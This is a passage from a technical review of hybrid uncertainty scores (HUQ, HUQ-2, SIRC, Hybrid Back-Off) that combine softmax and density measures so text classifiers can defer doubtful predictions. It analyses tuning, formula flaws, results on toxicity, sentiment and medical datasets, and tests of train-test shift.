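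Vazhentsev and colleagues discuss ToxiGen as their example in the main text. They report that HUQ-MD with α = 0.5 beats MD by 10.6% and SR by 9.6%. MD must therefore be slightly worse than SR in the plot they discuss, but it is clearly better in the five-seed average, so the plot probably shows a single run. Averaged over the seeds, HUQ-MD beats the better of its two inputs by only about 4%, which is a fairer estimate of how much mixing the scores helps on ToxiGen.

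### The thresholds matter less than the weight

On ImplicitHate, the effects of α and the threshold $\delta_{\max}$ are directly comparable because their plots use the same settings and probably come from the same run. Varying α changes the area by up to about 17 points out of roughly 390, while varying $\delta_{\max}$ from 80% to 100% changes it by about one point.

The α plots for ParaDetox, SST-5 and Amazon use $\delta_{\min} = 0$, which turns the switching off and leaves only the weighted average of ranks.

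HUQ-MD with ELECTRA had its two clearest wins on 20 Newsgroups and SST-5. For SST-5, tuning turned the switching off in two of the three plots and set $\delta_{\min}$ to 1% in the other. For 20 Newsgroups, it set $\delta_{\min}$ to 7%, 0 and 5%. The plain average probably accounts for most of the gain on both datasets, although the paper does not report five-seed results for the average separately.

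A team starting with a new classifier could therefore leave out the regions and tune α alone. This reduces the search from 143 rules to 11 and avoids the jumps at the region boundaries. The main reason to keep the regions is that on ToxiGen they improved on SR even with no weight on MD.

### Too few errors in the held-out data

Tuning depends on the number of errors in the held-out texts, because rankings cannot be compared using correct predictions alone. Applying the accuracies from the search for training settings to a fifth of each sampled training set gives rough error counts for ELECTRA. Amazon has about 1,100 errors, SST-5 about 700, and ToxiGen and 20 Newsgroups about 250 each. Jigsaw, Twitter and ImplicitHate each have somewhat more than 100. ParaDetox has only about 45 among 1,580 texts.

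With 45 errors, one confident mistake can determine the result. Suppose 44 of them are spread evenly over the most uncertain fifth of the texts, and the other ranks as the tenth most confident prediction. The 44 errors together add about 4.7 to the AUC-RC, and the confident one adds about 5.1. Almost any α that moves that one text up the uncertainty ranking will score better in the search, even if it makes the order of the other errors slightly worse. If the text's dataset label is wrong, the weight will have been tuned to an annotation mistake.

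Gogulapati fitted a logistic regression on 1,000 images with a similar number of errors, 76, and it did worse than confidence alone. The small number of errors may have contributed to that result. A grid search that includes α = 1 can at least give the distance zero weight.

The harm from adding distance also depended on how many predictions the classifier kept. Among the 5,000 most trusted images, there were 34 errors with the fused score and 8 with entropy. Among the top 9,000, there were 286 and 281. A moderation team that always defers 10% of its posts would hardly notice this difference, even though AUC-RC was 59% higher with distance than with softmax confidence and entropy alone. A team with a fixed workload could choose α by counting the errors left among the predictions it keeps. This count ignores how those errors rank, so a few confident mistakes cannot dominate it, but it needs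 a reasonable number of errors to be reliable.

### Held-out texts that are too familiar

Held-out texts usually come from the same source and period as the training texts, so they contain few of the unfamiliar inputs that a classifier receives later. Tuning on them may give the density score too little weight because they include few cases where it would help.

For example, suppose a toxicity filter defers 10% of its posts. It makes some errors on ambiguous posts with a density rank of 500 and a softmax rank of 950 out of 1,000, and others on posts in new slang with a density rank of 970 and a softmax rank of 300. If the two ranks are otherwise independent, the scores and the deferral cut-off are as follows.

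| α | Cut-off for deferral | Ambiguous error | Slang error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 821 | 590 (kept) | 836 (deferred) |
| 0.5 | 776 | 725 (kept) | 635 (kept) |
| 0.8 | 821 | 860 (deferred) | 434 (kept) |

If the held-out posts contain 45 ambiguous errors and five slang errors, tuning for this workload will select 0.8 over the other two weights. If new slang then spreads on the site and causes 60 errors a week, the filter will miss all of them. Equal weights would not be a safe compromise here, because a post that is extreme on only one score falls below the cut-off.

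The Twitter experiment has a different mismatch, because the held-out posts come from the training data while the test set contains only posts that annotators disagreed on. A weight tuned on easy posts may not be the best one for ambiguous posts. Adding unfamiliar or ambiguous texts to the validation data would help only if their proportions are similar to those in the data the filter will be used on.

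### The risk of equal weights on Amazon

A team without labelled validation data might set α to 0.5. That would be harmless on ToxiGen or 20 Newsgroups, where tuning gave about the same value, but risky on Amazon, where tuning consistently gave 0.9.

Suppose a classifier mislabels a "positive" product review as "very positive", and the review has a density rank of 200 and a softmax rank of 900. It correctly labels a second review, which is full of rare fishing terms and has a density rank of 950 and a softmax rank of 300. At α = 0.5 the scores are 550 and 625, so someone checking the highest scores first would see the correct prediction before the error. At α = 0.9 the scores are 830 and 365, so they would see the error first.

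With ELECTRA on Amazon, MD's area is 1,163 points higher than SR's. If equal weights added even a tenth of that gap to SR's area, the result would be 3.3% worse than SR alone, a loss larger than HUQ-MD's median gain of about 2.6%. The loss could be considerably larger, since half of the fused score would come from MD, the weaker input.

Heng and Soh found an even larger gap on Amazon reviews with DistilBERT, a smaller language model. The error rate among kept predictions, averaged over all coverage levels, was 12.2% with the highest softmax probability and 20.6% with MD. On a scale from 0 for a perfect ranking to 1 for random abstention, softmax scored 0.37 and MD scored 0.74.

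Using the classifier's mistakes on its training data produced a much better density score. The method computes one Mahalanobis distance from correctly classified training texts and another from misclassified ones, then compares the two. This lowered the average error rate from 20.6% to 12.7% without using softmax. Adding the softmax score lowered it to 11.9%, slightly better than softmax alone. When MD is as weak as it is on Amazon, replacing it may therefore help more than finding the right α.

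## HUQ-2: a smooth rule and its results on medical texts

Vazhentsev and colleagues revised HUQ for their 2025 experiments on medical texts because they saw two faults in it. Its uncertainty score jumps at the boundaries between regions, and of two equally ambiguous texts, the one less like the training data can score lower. The revised rule, HUQ-2, has no regions or thresholds and uses one formula for every text.

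### The formula

Let $r_s$ be a text's softmax rank and $r_d$ its density rank, both divided by the size of the reference set so that they run from 0 to 1. The HUQ-2 score is

$$U_{\mathrm{HUQ2}} = (1-\alpha)\,r_d^2\left(1-\frac{r_s}{c}\right) + \alpha\,r_s^2\left(1-\frac{r_d}{c}\right).$$

As before, α is the weight on softmax. The constant $c$ is 1, 2 or 3. These values only make sense for ranks between 0 and 1, because raw counts would make the factors in brackets negative for almost every text.

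Squaring makes one high rank count for more than two middling ones. A text with ranks of 0.9 and 0.1 has the same plain average as a text with two ranks of 0.5. After squaring, the averages are 0.41 and 0.25, so the text with the 0.9 rank comes first.

Each factor in brackets shrinks its term as the other rank rises. If a text is very unfamiliar, $1 - r_d/c$ reduces the softmax term by a third at $c = 3$ and by half at $c = 2$. This fits the argument that softmax is less reliable far from the training data. The density term shrinks in the same way when the softmax rank is high.

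For a very familiar text, $r_d$ is close to 0. The density term almost disappears and the softmax term is only slightly damped, so the score is roughly $\alpha r_s^2$. Squaring doesn't change the order of positive numbers, so HUQ-2 orders very familiar texts almost exactly as softmax response (SR) does. At $r_d = 0.1$ and α = 0.5, for example, the density term is at most 0.005, while the softmax term ranges from 0 to about 0.48. HUQ also used SR for familiar texts, but only below a threshold.

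When the classifier is confident, $r_s$ is close to 0, so HUQ-2 orders texts by density. HUQ, by contrast, averages the two ranks for such texts if they are unfamiliar.

Squaring and damping both raise the position of a text that is extreme on only one score. Suppose a post has the highest softmax rank and the lowest density rank, α is 0.5, and the two ranks are independent. A plain average puts the post at about 500th of 1,000. Averaging squared ranks without damping puts it at about 785th, and HUQ-2 with $c = 3$ puts it at about 930th. With $c = 2$, no text can score higher than this post. HUQ needed a separate rule for ambiguous in-distribution texts to get a similar result.

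In the earlier example of six posts, the plain average put the new slang post third, behind the quoted insult. HUQ-2 with $c = 3$ and α = 0.5 gives the sarcastic jibe 0.54, the slang post 0.48 and the quoted insult 0.43, so moderators with time to review only two posts would now see the slang post.

The next table shows HUQ-2 scores for the four posts from the worked example for HUQ, again with α = 0.5. The HUQ scores are divided by 1,000, and only the order within a column matters.

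| Post | Density rank | Softmax rank | HUQ | HUQ-2, $c=1$ | HUQ-2, $c=2$ | HUQ-2, $c=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine reply | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Sarcastic jibe in familiar words | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Clear insult in new slang | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Sarcastic jibe in new slang | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.56 |

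The jibe in new slang should rank first, but HUQ ranks it second. HUQ-2 ranks it first only with $c = 3$. With $c = 1$, HUQ-2 does worse than HUQ, scoring the jibe barely above the routine reply.

HUQ-2 removes the jumps. Moving the familiar jibe from density rank 100 to 101 nearly halved its HUQ score, but it changes the HUQ-2 score by less than 0.0001 at $c = 3$.

### When a higher rank lowers the score

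The problem with the slang jibe comes from the damping, which reduces both terms for a text that ranks high on both scores. The table below shows how the score of a text with the highest possible softmax rank changes as its density rank rises, with α = 0.5.

| Density rank | $c=1$ | $c=2$ | $c=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
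| 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

With $c = 1$, the score falls to 0. The most ambiguous and least familiar text in the reference set then gets the same score as a text at the bottom of both lists, so a filter would accept it automatically. With $c = 2$, a text at the top of both lists scores no higher than a text at the top of one and the bottom of the other. With $c = 3$, the text at the top of both lists scores highest, but the score still dips before it rises.

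Differentiating the formula with respect to the density rank shows where this happens. A higher density rank lowers the score whenever

$$r_d < \frac{\alpha\,r_s^2}{2(1-\alpha)(c-r_s)}.$$

At $c = 3$ and α = 0.5, the limit is 0.25 for a text with a softmax rank of 1 and only 0.05 for a text with a softmax rank of 0.5. The dip is also shallow. If the ranks are independent, a text with the highest softmax rank places about 930th if its density rank is 0 and about 900th if its density rank is 0.25. A filter that defers 8% of posts would send the first, more familiar text to a moderator and accept the second, but this would affect few texts.

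Unequal weights make the fault worse. A text at the top of both lists scores $1 - 1/c$ whatever the weight, while a text at the top of the softmax list and the bottom of the density list scores α. With $c = 3$, the text that looks worst on both scores ranks below the other whenever α is above two thirds. When α is below one third, it ranks below a text at the top of the density list and the bottom of the softmax list. In the main plots from the 2023 experiments, four of the eight chosen weights fell outside the range from one third to two thirds. Those weights were for HUQ, so tuning HUQ-2 on the same data might give different ones.

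Unlike HUQ, HUQ-2 also cannot fall back on a single score. With α = 1, its formula becomes $r_s^2(1 - r_d/c)$, so a higher density rank lowers the score when it should raise it. With $c = 3$, a text with a softmax rank of 0.9 and the highest density rank scores 0.54, while a less ambiguous text with a softmax rank of 0.75 and the lowest density rank scores 0.56.

Removing the damping would fix both problems. A weighted average of squared ranks changes smoothly, orders very familiar texts by SR, and never falls when one of its inputs rises. It also reduces to either input at α = 0 or 1. But texts extreme on only one score would drop down the order, from about 930th to 785th in the example above. Larger values of $c$ would give results in between. Testing the undamped version would show whether the damping is useful.

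These calculations apply to the formula as printed. The results below come from the code, which may scale the ranks differently or contain another detail missing from the formula. Anyone reusing HUQ-2 should check that a text at the top of both lists gets the highest score.

### Results on medical texts

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested HUQ-2 on three larger medical tasks and five small mental health datasets. Two of the larger tasks use MIMIC, a collection of anonymised records from a Boston hospital. In one, the classifier predicts whether a patient will die. In the other, it assigns diagnosis codes to records from MIMIC-IV, a later version of the collection. In the third task, it predicts a diagnosis from the notes of an outpatient visit.

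They trained each classifier with five random seeds, except on the outpatient visits, where they used one model. They tuned the hybrid scores on validation data. The table shows the normalised area for abstention on up to 50% of cases, where 0 is random abstention and 1 is a perfect ranking of errors. Higher is better, unlike in the 2023 tables.

| Task | SR | MD | HUQ | HUQ-2 | Density score in the hybrids |
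|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV diagnosis codes | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.34 | MD |
| Mortality | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.47 | MD |
| Outpatient diagnoses | 0.40 | −0.06 | 0.47 | 0.44 | RDE |

Suppose a classifier has an error rate of 10%. Abstaining at random leaves the rate at 10%, and a perfect ranking lowers the average rate over this half of the curve to about 1%. Scores of 0.25, 0.31 and 0.34 then correspond to average error rates of 7.8%, 7.2% and 7.0%. HUQ provides most of the improvement over SR, and HUQ-2 adds a little more.

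Combining scores works well for diagnosis codes and mortality, where SR and MD are almost equally strong and both hybrids clearly beat them. On mortality, HUQ gains 0.07 over SR, and HUQ-2 gains 0.09.

Monte Carlo dropout scores 0.49 on the mortality task, slightly above HUQ-2's 0.47. That difference is a weak reason to accept dropout's extra computing time, even for a hospital that processes records overnight.

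On the outpatient data, MD scores −0.06, slightly worse than abstaining at random. HUQ with MD scores 0.40, the same as SR alone, so tuning probably gave MD little or no influence. Replacing MD with RDE, another density score, raises HUQ to 0.47. For this classifier, the choice of density score mattered more than the choice between HUQ and HUQ-2.

HUQ-2 with RDE scores 0.44, which is 0.03 below HUQ with the same density score. This may be partly because HUQ-2 cannot switch off either input, but the comparison uses one trained model, and another seed could reverse the difference.

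The five mental health datasets are too small to provide much evidence. They contain 190 to 557 records each, and the results vary widely between seeds. MD alone scores best on two of the five, so combining it with SR made the results worse there.

The results are so unstable because a small test set contains few errors. As a rough estimate, using a fifth of the smallest dataset for testing gives 38 records, and a classifier with 80% accuracy gets about eight of them wrong. Moving one of these errors from 10th to 30th place in the uncertainty ranking changes the normalised score by about 0.15, which is five times the largest difference between HUQ and HUQ-2 in the table above. Tuning is just as unstable, because a validation set of this size also has only a handful of errors for choosing α and $c$.

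The experiments support combining SR with a density score on medical texts, but they don't establish that HUQ-2 is better than HUQ. HUQ-2 is ahead by 0.03 and 0.02 on two of the larger tasks and behind by 0.03 on the third. The comparison also doesn't include the toxicity, sentiment and topic datasets from 2023, or a plain rank average tuned the same way, which is the natural baseline for a new formula.

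Vazhentsev's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty Quantification in Natural Language Processing* (2025), covers the hybrid approach along with methods for text generation. In the introduction, Vazhentsev lists HUQ as a new method and presents the medical finding as evidence that combining aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty helps in healthcare. The results fit that broader claim better than they fit the claim that HUQ-2 beats HUQ.

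HUQ-2 is still easier to tune because it has two settings, α and $c$, instead of a weight and two thresholds. With the 11 weights used in 2023, a search would cover 33 combinations instead of 143. Someone who wants a smooth rule could reasonably try HUQ-2 with $c = 3$, but should compare it with SR alone and with the plain average on the same validation data.

### SIRC: a smooth rule without ranks

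*Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) had already proposed a smooth way to combine softmax with a feature score in image classifiers, called Softmax Information Retaining Combination (SIRC). SIRC is meant to help a classifier abstain both on images it would misclassify and on images that belong to none of its classes, such as a photo of a car shown to a classifier of pets.

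SIRC combines two confidence scores, which are high when a prediction looks safe. $S_1$ comes from the softmax output and has a maximum of $S_1^{\max}$. $S_2$ comes from the features and is lower for unfamiliar inputs. The combined confidence is

$$C = -\bigl(S_1^{\max} - S_1\bigr)\bigl(1 + e^{-b(S_2 - a)}\bigr).$$

Xia and Bouganis set $a$ to the mean of $S_2$ on familiar data minus three standard deviations, and $b$ to one divided by the standard deviation. These settings require no error labels or examples of unfamiliar images.

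If $S_1$ is the highest class probability, its maximum is 1 and the first bracket is simply SR. Let $t$ be the number of standard deviations by which $S_2$ falls below its mean. Reversing the sign gives an uncertainty score:

$$U_{\mathrm{SIRC}} = U_{\mathrm{SR}}\,\bigl(1 + e^{\,t-3}\bigr).$$

SIRC therefore multiplies SR by a factor that depends on how unfamiliar the input is.

| Standard deviations below the mean ($t$) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
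|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor applied to SR | 1.05 | 1.14 | 1.37 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 8.4 | 21 |

For ordinary inputs, the factor is close to 1 and the ranking is almost the same as with SR. Beyond about three standard deviations, the factor grows quickly. A post with an SR of 0.03 would score 0.63 at six standard deviations, higher than the 0.50 for a sarcastic post with an SR of 0.48 and average familiarity.

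A rank average is much more sensitive than SIRC to density differences among ordinary inputs. With equal weights, moving a text from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the density score raises its fused score by 0.4, although neither position is unusual. If the feature score is Gaussian, the same move raises the SIRC score by only about 16%. Xia and Bouganis similarly object that a direct weighted sum of softmax and feature scores detects more unfamiliar images only by becoming worse at separating right from wrong predictions on familiar ones.

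SIRC also avoids the main fault in HUQ-2, because the SIRC score never falls when SR rises or when an input becomes less familiar. SIRC uses the size of the distance, so it can distinguish a slightly unusual input from an extremely unusual one even if both lie beyond the whole reference set.

One drawback of multiplication, however, is that SIRC is 0 whenever rounding makes SR exactly 0, no matter how unfamiliar the input is. Even without rounding, a very confident mistake needs a very large factor to get a high score. A text with an SR of 0.0001 would have to be about 11.5 standard deviations from the mean to score 0.5. A rank average could raise such a text's score much more easily.

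#### Results on images

Xia and Bouganis trained a ResNet-50 image network five times on 200 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network misclassified 19% of the test images. They then tested it on nine sets of unfamiliar images, including plants and animals, textures, frames from colonoscopy videos, and random noise.

One feature score was the total size of the entries in the feature vector. The other was the residual, the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions of variation in the training data. The table shows the share of misclassified and unfamiliar images that each method accepted when its threshold kept 95% of correct predictions. Lower values are better. The last column is the average over the nine sets.

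| Score | Misclassified images accepted | Unfamiliar images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 52.1% | 43.3% |
| SIRC: highest class probability and residual | 52.1% | 35.0% |
| Entropy | 54.1% | 38.2% |
| SIRC: entropy and residual | 54.0% | 30.1% |
| Residual alone | 96.5% | 79.0% |
| ViM | 78.1% | 38.1% |

ViM detects unfamiliar images by adding the residual to a score based on the network's raw outputs. It rejects more unfamiliar images than the highest class probability does, but it accepts many more images that the network misclassifies. SIRC detects unfamiliar images better than both softmax scores do, and it detects misclassified ones about as well.

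The residual is a poor score on its own, so the gain comes from the few images where it is extreme. On random noise, adding it to entropy reduced the share of accepted images from 52% to 5%. On the colonoscopy frames, the residual was worse than random guessing, yet SIRC accepted only about half a percentage point more frames than entropy alone. ViM accepted 30 percentage points more than the raw-output score without the residual.

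SIRC does not help with every kind of unfamiliar image. On images from other ImageNet classes similar to the training classes, adding the residual to entropy raised the share of these images accepted from 58.5% to 58.9%. They may be the closest match to new slang on a discussion site, since most of the wording there is still familiar.

Xia and Bouganis tested only images, and their method, SIRC, assumes that the feature score cannot separate right from wrong predictions on familiar inputs. They confirmed this for their two scores, which did no better than chance. The assumption often fails for MD on text, most clearly on ParaDetox, where MD carries more information about the classifier's errors than SR does. SIRC would use little of that information unless the errors' MD scores were several standard deviations from the mean, whereas a rank average uses it across the whole range.

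The best score also depends on the mix of inputs. In the image experiments, the highest class probability remained best when mistakes on familiar images made up most of the total penalty. SIRC overtook it as the share of unfamiliar images grew, or as accepting one was penalized more heavily.

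## When test texts differ from training texts

HUQ seems to show the opposite pattern to SIRC. Vazhentsev and colleagues report that HUQ gained least on the datasets whose test texts seemed to differ most from the training texts. If they are right, HUQ would be least useful when a site's posts drift away from its filter's training data.

### The train-test discriminator

For each of the eight datasets, Vazhentsev and colleagues used the fine-tuned ELECTRA classifier to compute feature vectors for the training and test texts. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict from a vector which set the text came from. If both sets come from the same distribution, the regression should do no better than chance. If it does well, they infer a covariate shift, a change in the kind of text the classifier receives.

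F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, measures how well the regression tells test texts from training texts. Precision is the share of texts labelled "test" that are test texts, and recall is the share of test texts that the regression labels "test". The table compares F1 with the gain from HUQ-DDU, which is the reduction in the area under the risk-coverage curve (AUC-RC) relative to the better of softmax response (SR) and DDU.

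| Dataset | F1 of the discriminator | Gain from HUQ-DDU |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 0.75 | 0.3% |
| Jigsaw | 0.69 | 1.8% |
| ImplicitHate | 0.66 | 0.02% |
| Twitter | 0.35 | 1.9% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08 | 7.2% |
| ParaDetox | 0.02 | 4.6% |
| SST-5 | 0.00 | 3.9% |
| ToxiGen | 0.00 | 11.0% |

The paper gives the rank correlation between the two columns as 0.8, but calculating it from the table gives −0.80. The text describes high F1 going with low gains, so the paper omitted a minus sign. Two of the gains also disagree with the paper's AUC-RC results, which imply gains of about 0.2% for ImplicitHate and 0.4% for Amazon. Correcting them doesn't change the order of the datasets, so the correlation stays the same.

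The paper reports this correlation only for HUQ-DDU with ELECTRA. For ELECTRA, the same calculation gives −0.30 with HUQ-MD and −0.20 with HUQ-RDE. For BERT, it gives −0.34 with HUQ-DDU, 0.01 with HUQ-MD and 0.42 with HUQ-RDE. With only eight datasets, chance alone would rarely produce a correlation stronger than about 0.74 in either direction, and only the reported one is that strong. The BERT correlations are a weaker test because the F1 scores come from ELECTRA's features, but a real difference between a dataset's training and test texts should affect both models.

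### Do density scores catch the errors?

Vazhentsev and colleagues argue that adding softmax uncertainty helps little under a large shift because most mistakes are then on out-of-distribution texts, which density scores already handle well.

If so, density scores alone should beat SR on the datasets with high F1, but they mostly do worse. The next table shows how much higher or lower each density score's AUC-RC is than SR's on the four datasets with the highest F1. A positive number means the density score is worse.

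| Dataset | Model | MD | DDU | RDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | ELECTRA | +33% | +33% | +63% |
| Amazon | BERT | +26% | +19% | +56% |
| Jigsaw | ELECTRA | −10% | +52% | −17% |
| Jigsaw | BERT | +29% | +207% | +2% |
| ImplicitHate | ELECTRA | +2% | +1% | +3% |
| ImplicitHate | BERT | −3% | +1% | +1% |
| Twitter | ELECTRA | +3% | +3% | +20% |
| Twitter | BERT | +4% | +3% | +15% |

Across the four datasets, a density score beats SR in only three of 24 comparisons. The differences on ImplicitHate are well within the variation between training runs, so they are weak evidence. Density scores beat SR in 19 of 24 comparisons on the four datasets with F1 near zero, where the explanation gives no reason to expect them to do especially well.

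Elsewhere in the paper, Vazhentsev and colleagues explain the weak density results on Amazon, Twitter and Jigsaw differently. They suggest that most of the classifier's mistakes on these datasets come from ambiguity, which density scores are not designed to detect. The two explanations cannot both be true of Amazon, and the results support ambiguity. Neighbouring ratings are easy to confuse even when the words in a review are familiar. The Twitter test set is ambiguous by design because it consists of posts on which annotators disagreed.

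This suggests a simpler reason for the small gains. HUQ can add little to SR when the density score is much worse than SR, as on Amazon. A high F1 does not always go with a weak density score, however. On Jigsaw, the dataset with the second-highest F1, both MD and RDE beat SR with ELECTRA. HUQ-MD lowered the AUC-RC there by 5.9% compared with MD, its second-largest gain with ELECTRA.

### F1 depends on the sizes of the two sets

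The F1 scores may not measure shift. If the training and test texts do not differ, a logistic regression gives every text the same probability of being a test text, equal to the share of test texts, $p$. With the usual threshold of one half, it assigns every text to the larger set.

If the test set is larger, the regression labels everything "test". Its precision is $p$ and its recall is 1, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

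If the test set is smaller than the training set, the regression never predicts "test" and its F1 is 0. With no shift, F1 therefore jumps from 0 to about 0.68 as the share of test texts rises from 49% to 51%.

The formula is a special case of a result by Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*. They consider a classifier with no useful information that labels $c$ examples as positive, in a dataset with $a$ actual positives. If $b$ is the share of the dataset that is positive, the classifier's expected F1 is $2bc/(a+c)$. This grows with $c$, so the classifier gets its best expected F1 by labelling everything positive.

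The table below applies this to the set sizes in the HUQ paper, a comparison that Vazhentsev and colleagues did not make. It assumes that the regression used the sampled texts from the main experiments, not the full datasets. It also assumes that the 10% evaluation samples of ParaDetox, Jigsaw and ImplicitHate come from pools of the same size as the training samples. Finally, it assumes that the regression uses a threshold of one half, with "test" as the positive class. The choice of positive class is fairly safe, because the F1 of 0.00 on ToxiGen would be hard to explain if "training" were the positive class.

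| Dataset | Training texts | Test texts | Test share | F1 with no signal | Reported F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 20,740 | 29,600 | 59% | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Jigsaw | 15,960 | 15,960 | 50% | up to 0.67 | 0.69 |
| ImplicitHate | 2,150 | 2,150 | 50% | up to 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 11,300 | 7,500 | 40% | 0 | 0.08 |
| ParaDetox | 7,900 | 3,950 | 33% | 0 | 0.02 |
| SST-5 | 8,500 | 1,100 | 11% | 0 | 0.00 |
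| ToxiGen | 9,000 | 900 | 9% | 0 | 0.00 |

Twitter is missing because the paper does not give the size of its test set. For each of the other seven datasets, the reported F1 is within 0.08 of what a regression could score without detecting any difference.

The match is less convincing for Jigsaw and ImplicitHate than for Amazon. With sets of equal size, a regression with no signal might label everything "test" and score 0.67, but it might also label half the texts "test" at random and score 0.50. A regression that correctly identified 69% of each set would also score 0.69, so there may be a real difference on Jigsaw. F1 alone doesn't rule out a real difference on Amazon either, because a precision of 70% with a recall of 81% also gives 0.75.

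Lipton and colleagues also stress that F1 treats the two classes differently. If "training" were the positive class, a regression with no signal would score 0.95 on ToxiGen, 0.94 on SST-5 and 0 on Amazon, so the datasets that appear to have the least shift would appear to have the most.

The share of test texts also predicts the gains at least as well as F1 does. Over the seven datasets in the table, its rank correlation with the gain from HUQ-DDU is −0.79, compared with −0.70 for F1. Set sizes don't measure how much test texts differ from training texts, so the published correlation is weak evidence that shift limits HUQ.

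The features cause a separate problem, because they come from a network that was trained on one of the two sets. ELECTRA made 13 passes over the training texts on Jigsaw and 15 on ImplicitHate. A network that has partly memorised its training texts may give them different features from new texts, even if both come from the same source. The regression could then be separating texts by whether the network was trained on them.

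The regression may have memorised texts too. The paper does not mention a held-out set for it. ImplicitHate has only about 4,300 texts across the two sets, and each feature vector has 768 entries. A linear classifier fitted to random labels for that many texts would still match about 68% of those labels.

*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) describes a procedure that avoids most of these problems. It takes the same number of examples from each source, shuffles them, and trains the classifier on one part. It then compares the classifier's accuracy on the other part with chance and computes a p-value. For a fine-tuned network, it would also help to compare the test texts with held-out texts from the training source, so that the network has seen neither set.

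Vazhentsev and colleagues also support their conclusion with two-dimensional maps of the features. On ImplicitHate and Twitter, some regions contain test texts but no training texts, whereas on ParaDetox and ToxiGen the training texts cover the whole test set. The gaps are some evidence that the test texts differ from the training texts, and on Twitter they almost certainly do, given how the researchers chose the test posts. But coverage also depends on the sizes of the sets. ToxiGen has ten training texts for every test text and ImplicitHate has one, so gaps are more likely on ImplicitHate even if its training and test texts are alike.

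### The switching rule on language-model answers

A direct test would change the training data and keep the test data fixed. No such experiment exists for HUQ on the eight datasets, but one exists for a version of HUQ used on answers written by language models. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025) describes this version, which keeps HUQ's three cases but changes both inputs.

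They replace SR with one minus the probability that the model assigns to its whole answer, and MD with a score called SATMD, which they build in four steps.

1. Collect the model's answers to training questions and keep the good ones.
2. At each layer of the model, fit a centre and a covariance matrix to the features of the tokens (words or parts of words) in those answers.
3. For each answer, compute the Mahalanobis distance of every token and average over the tokens, giving one number per layer.
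4. Compress these numbers to ten components and fit a linear regression that predicts how poor the answer is.

A variant, SATRMD, first subtracts each token's distance to a background collection of text. Unlike plain MD, both scores are learned from graded answers, so an answer counts as in-distribution if the regression predicts it will be good, whether or not it resembles the training data.

In the original tests, Vazhentsev and colleagues trained on all datasets except the one they were testing on. They used the prediction-rejection ratio, which, like the normalised area in the medical study, is 0 for random abstention and 1 for a perfect ranking. The results looked encouraging: HUQ with SATRMD had the best average rank, ahead of the answer's probability alone. It was ahead on four of seven measures, but three of those leads were between 0.006 and 0.062. The fourth was on MMLU, a multiple-choice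 test, where it scored 0.77 against 0.41.

In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) tested the same methods under larger shifts. Their framework, ProbeDrift, always uses 1,800 training examples but makes them progressively less like the test data. The table shows the prediction-rejection ratio for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over three question sets whose answers are about two words long.

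| Training data | HUQ with SATMD | HUQ with SATRMD | Answer probability alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Nine other datasets, mixed tasks | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| One other question-answering dataset | −0.14 | −0.08 | 0.57 |
| Three summarisation datasets | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| One summarisation dataset | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.57 |

Under the mild shift in the second row, HUQ with SATMD does as well as it does without a shift. Its lead of 0.02 over the answer's probability is too small to mean much, since the results come from a single random seed. The fall to 0.22 when the training task changes is much larger than the variation between seeds. For another method in the study, averaged over three datasets, the standard deviation in that setting was 0.05. Grading answers by exact match instead of estimated factual consistency gives nearly the same fall,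 from 0.66 to 0.23. With Gemma-2-9B, another model of similar size, HUQ with SATMD falls from 0.59 to 0.10.

The rows are not strictly in order of difficulty. The lowest scores come from training only on MedQUAD, a dataset with the same task and long medical answers. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that their settings mix changes of task, subject and answer length, so the lower scores can't be attributed to any one of these changes.

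Tuning probably explains part of the failure. After training on summaries, HUQ with SATMD scores 0.22 and SATMD alone scores 0.21, so the hybrid hardly benefits from the answer's probability, even though the probability is by far the better signal for short answers. On two of the three summarisation datasets, the probability predicts quality poorly, scoring −0.13 and 0.10. A fusion weight tuned on summaries would therefore favour SATMD, which would be wrong for short answers.

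The last column stays at 0.57 because the answer's probability requires no training examples and the language model answers the same questions in every row. ProbeDrift shifts the data used to train the uncertainty score but not the data the language model learned from. When a toxicity filter processes new slang, the shift affects its softmax layer too. The experiment is good evidence that a learned score and a tuned weight can fail on new data, but it does not show that SR would remain reliable under the same shift.

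### Hybrid Back-Off

Stacey and colleagues responded with a different way of combining scores, Hybrid Back-Off (HBO). HBO relies more on the output probability as answers move further from the training data, whereas HUQ uses the output probability alone only when the distance from the training data is below its first threshold.

HBO combines the answer's probability with a small neural network, called a probe, that predicts from the language model's middle-layer features whether an answer is correct. Mahalanobis distance only sets the weights. To score an answer, HBO ranks its distance among the $N$ training distances plus its own and divides the rank by $N+1$, giving a value $R$ between 0 and 1. The weight on the output probability is

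$$w = \begin{cases} R + 0.5 & \text{if } R \le 0.5,\\ 1 & \text{if } R > 0.5,\end{cases}$$

and the uncertainty score is

$$U_{\mathrm{HBO}} = (1-w)\,r_{\text{probe}} + w\,r_{\text{prob}}.$$

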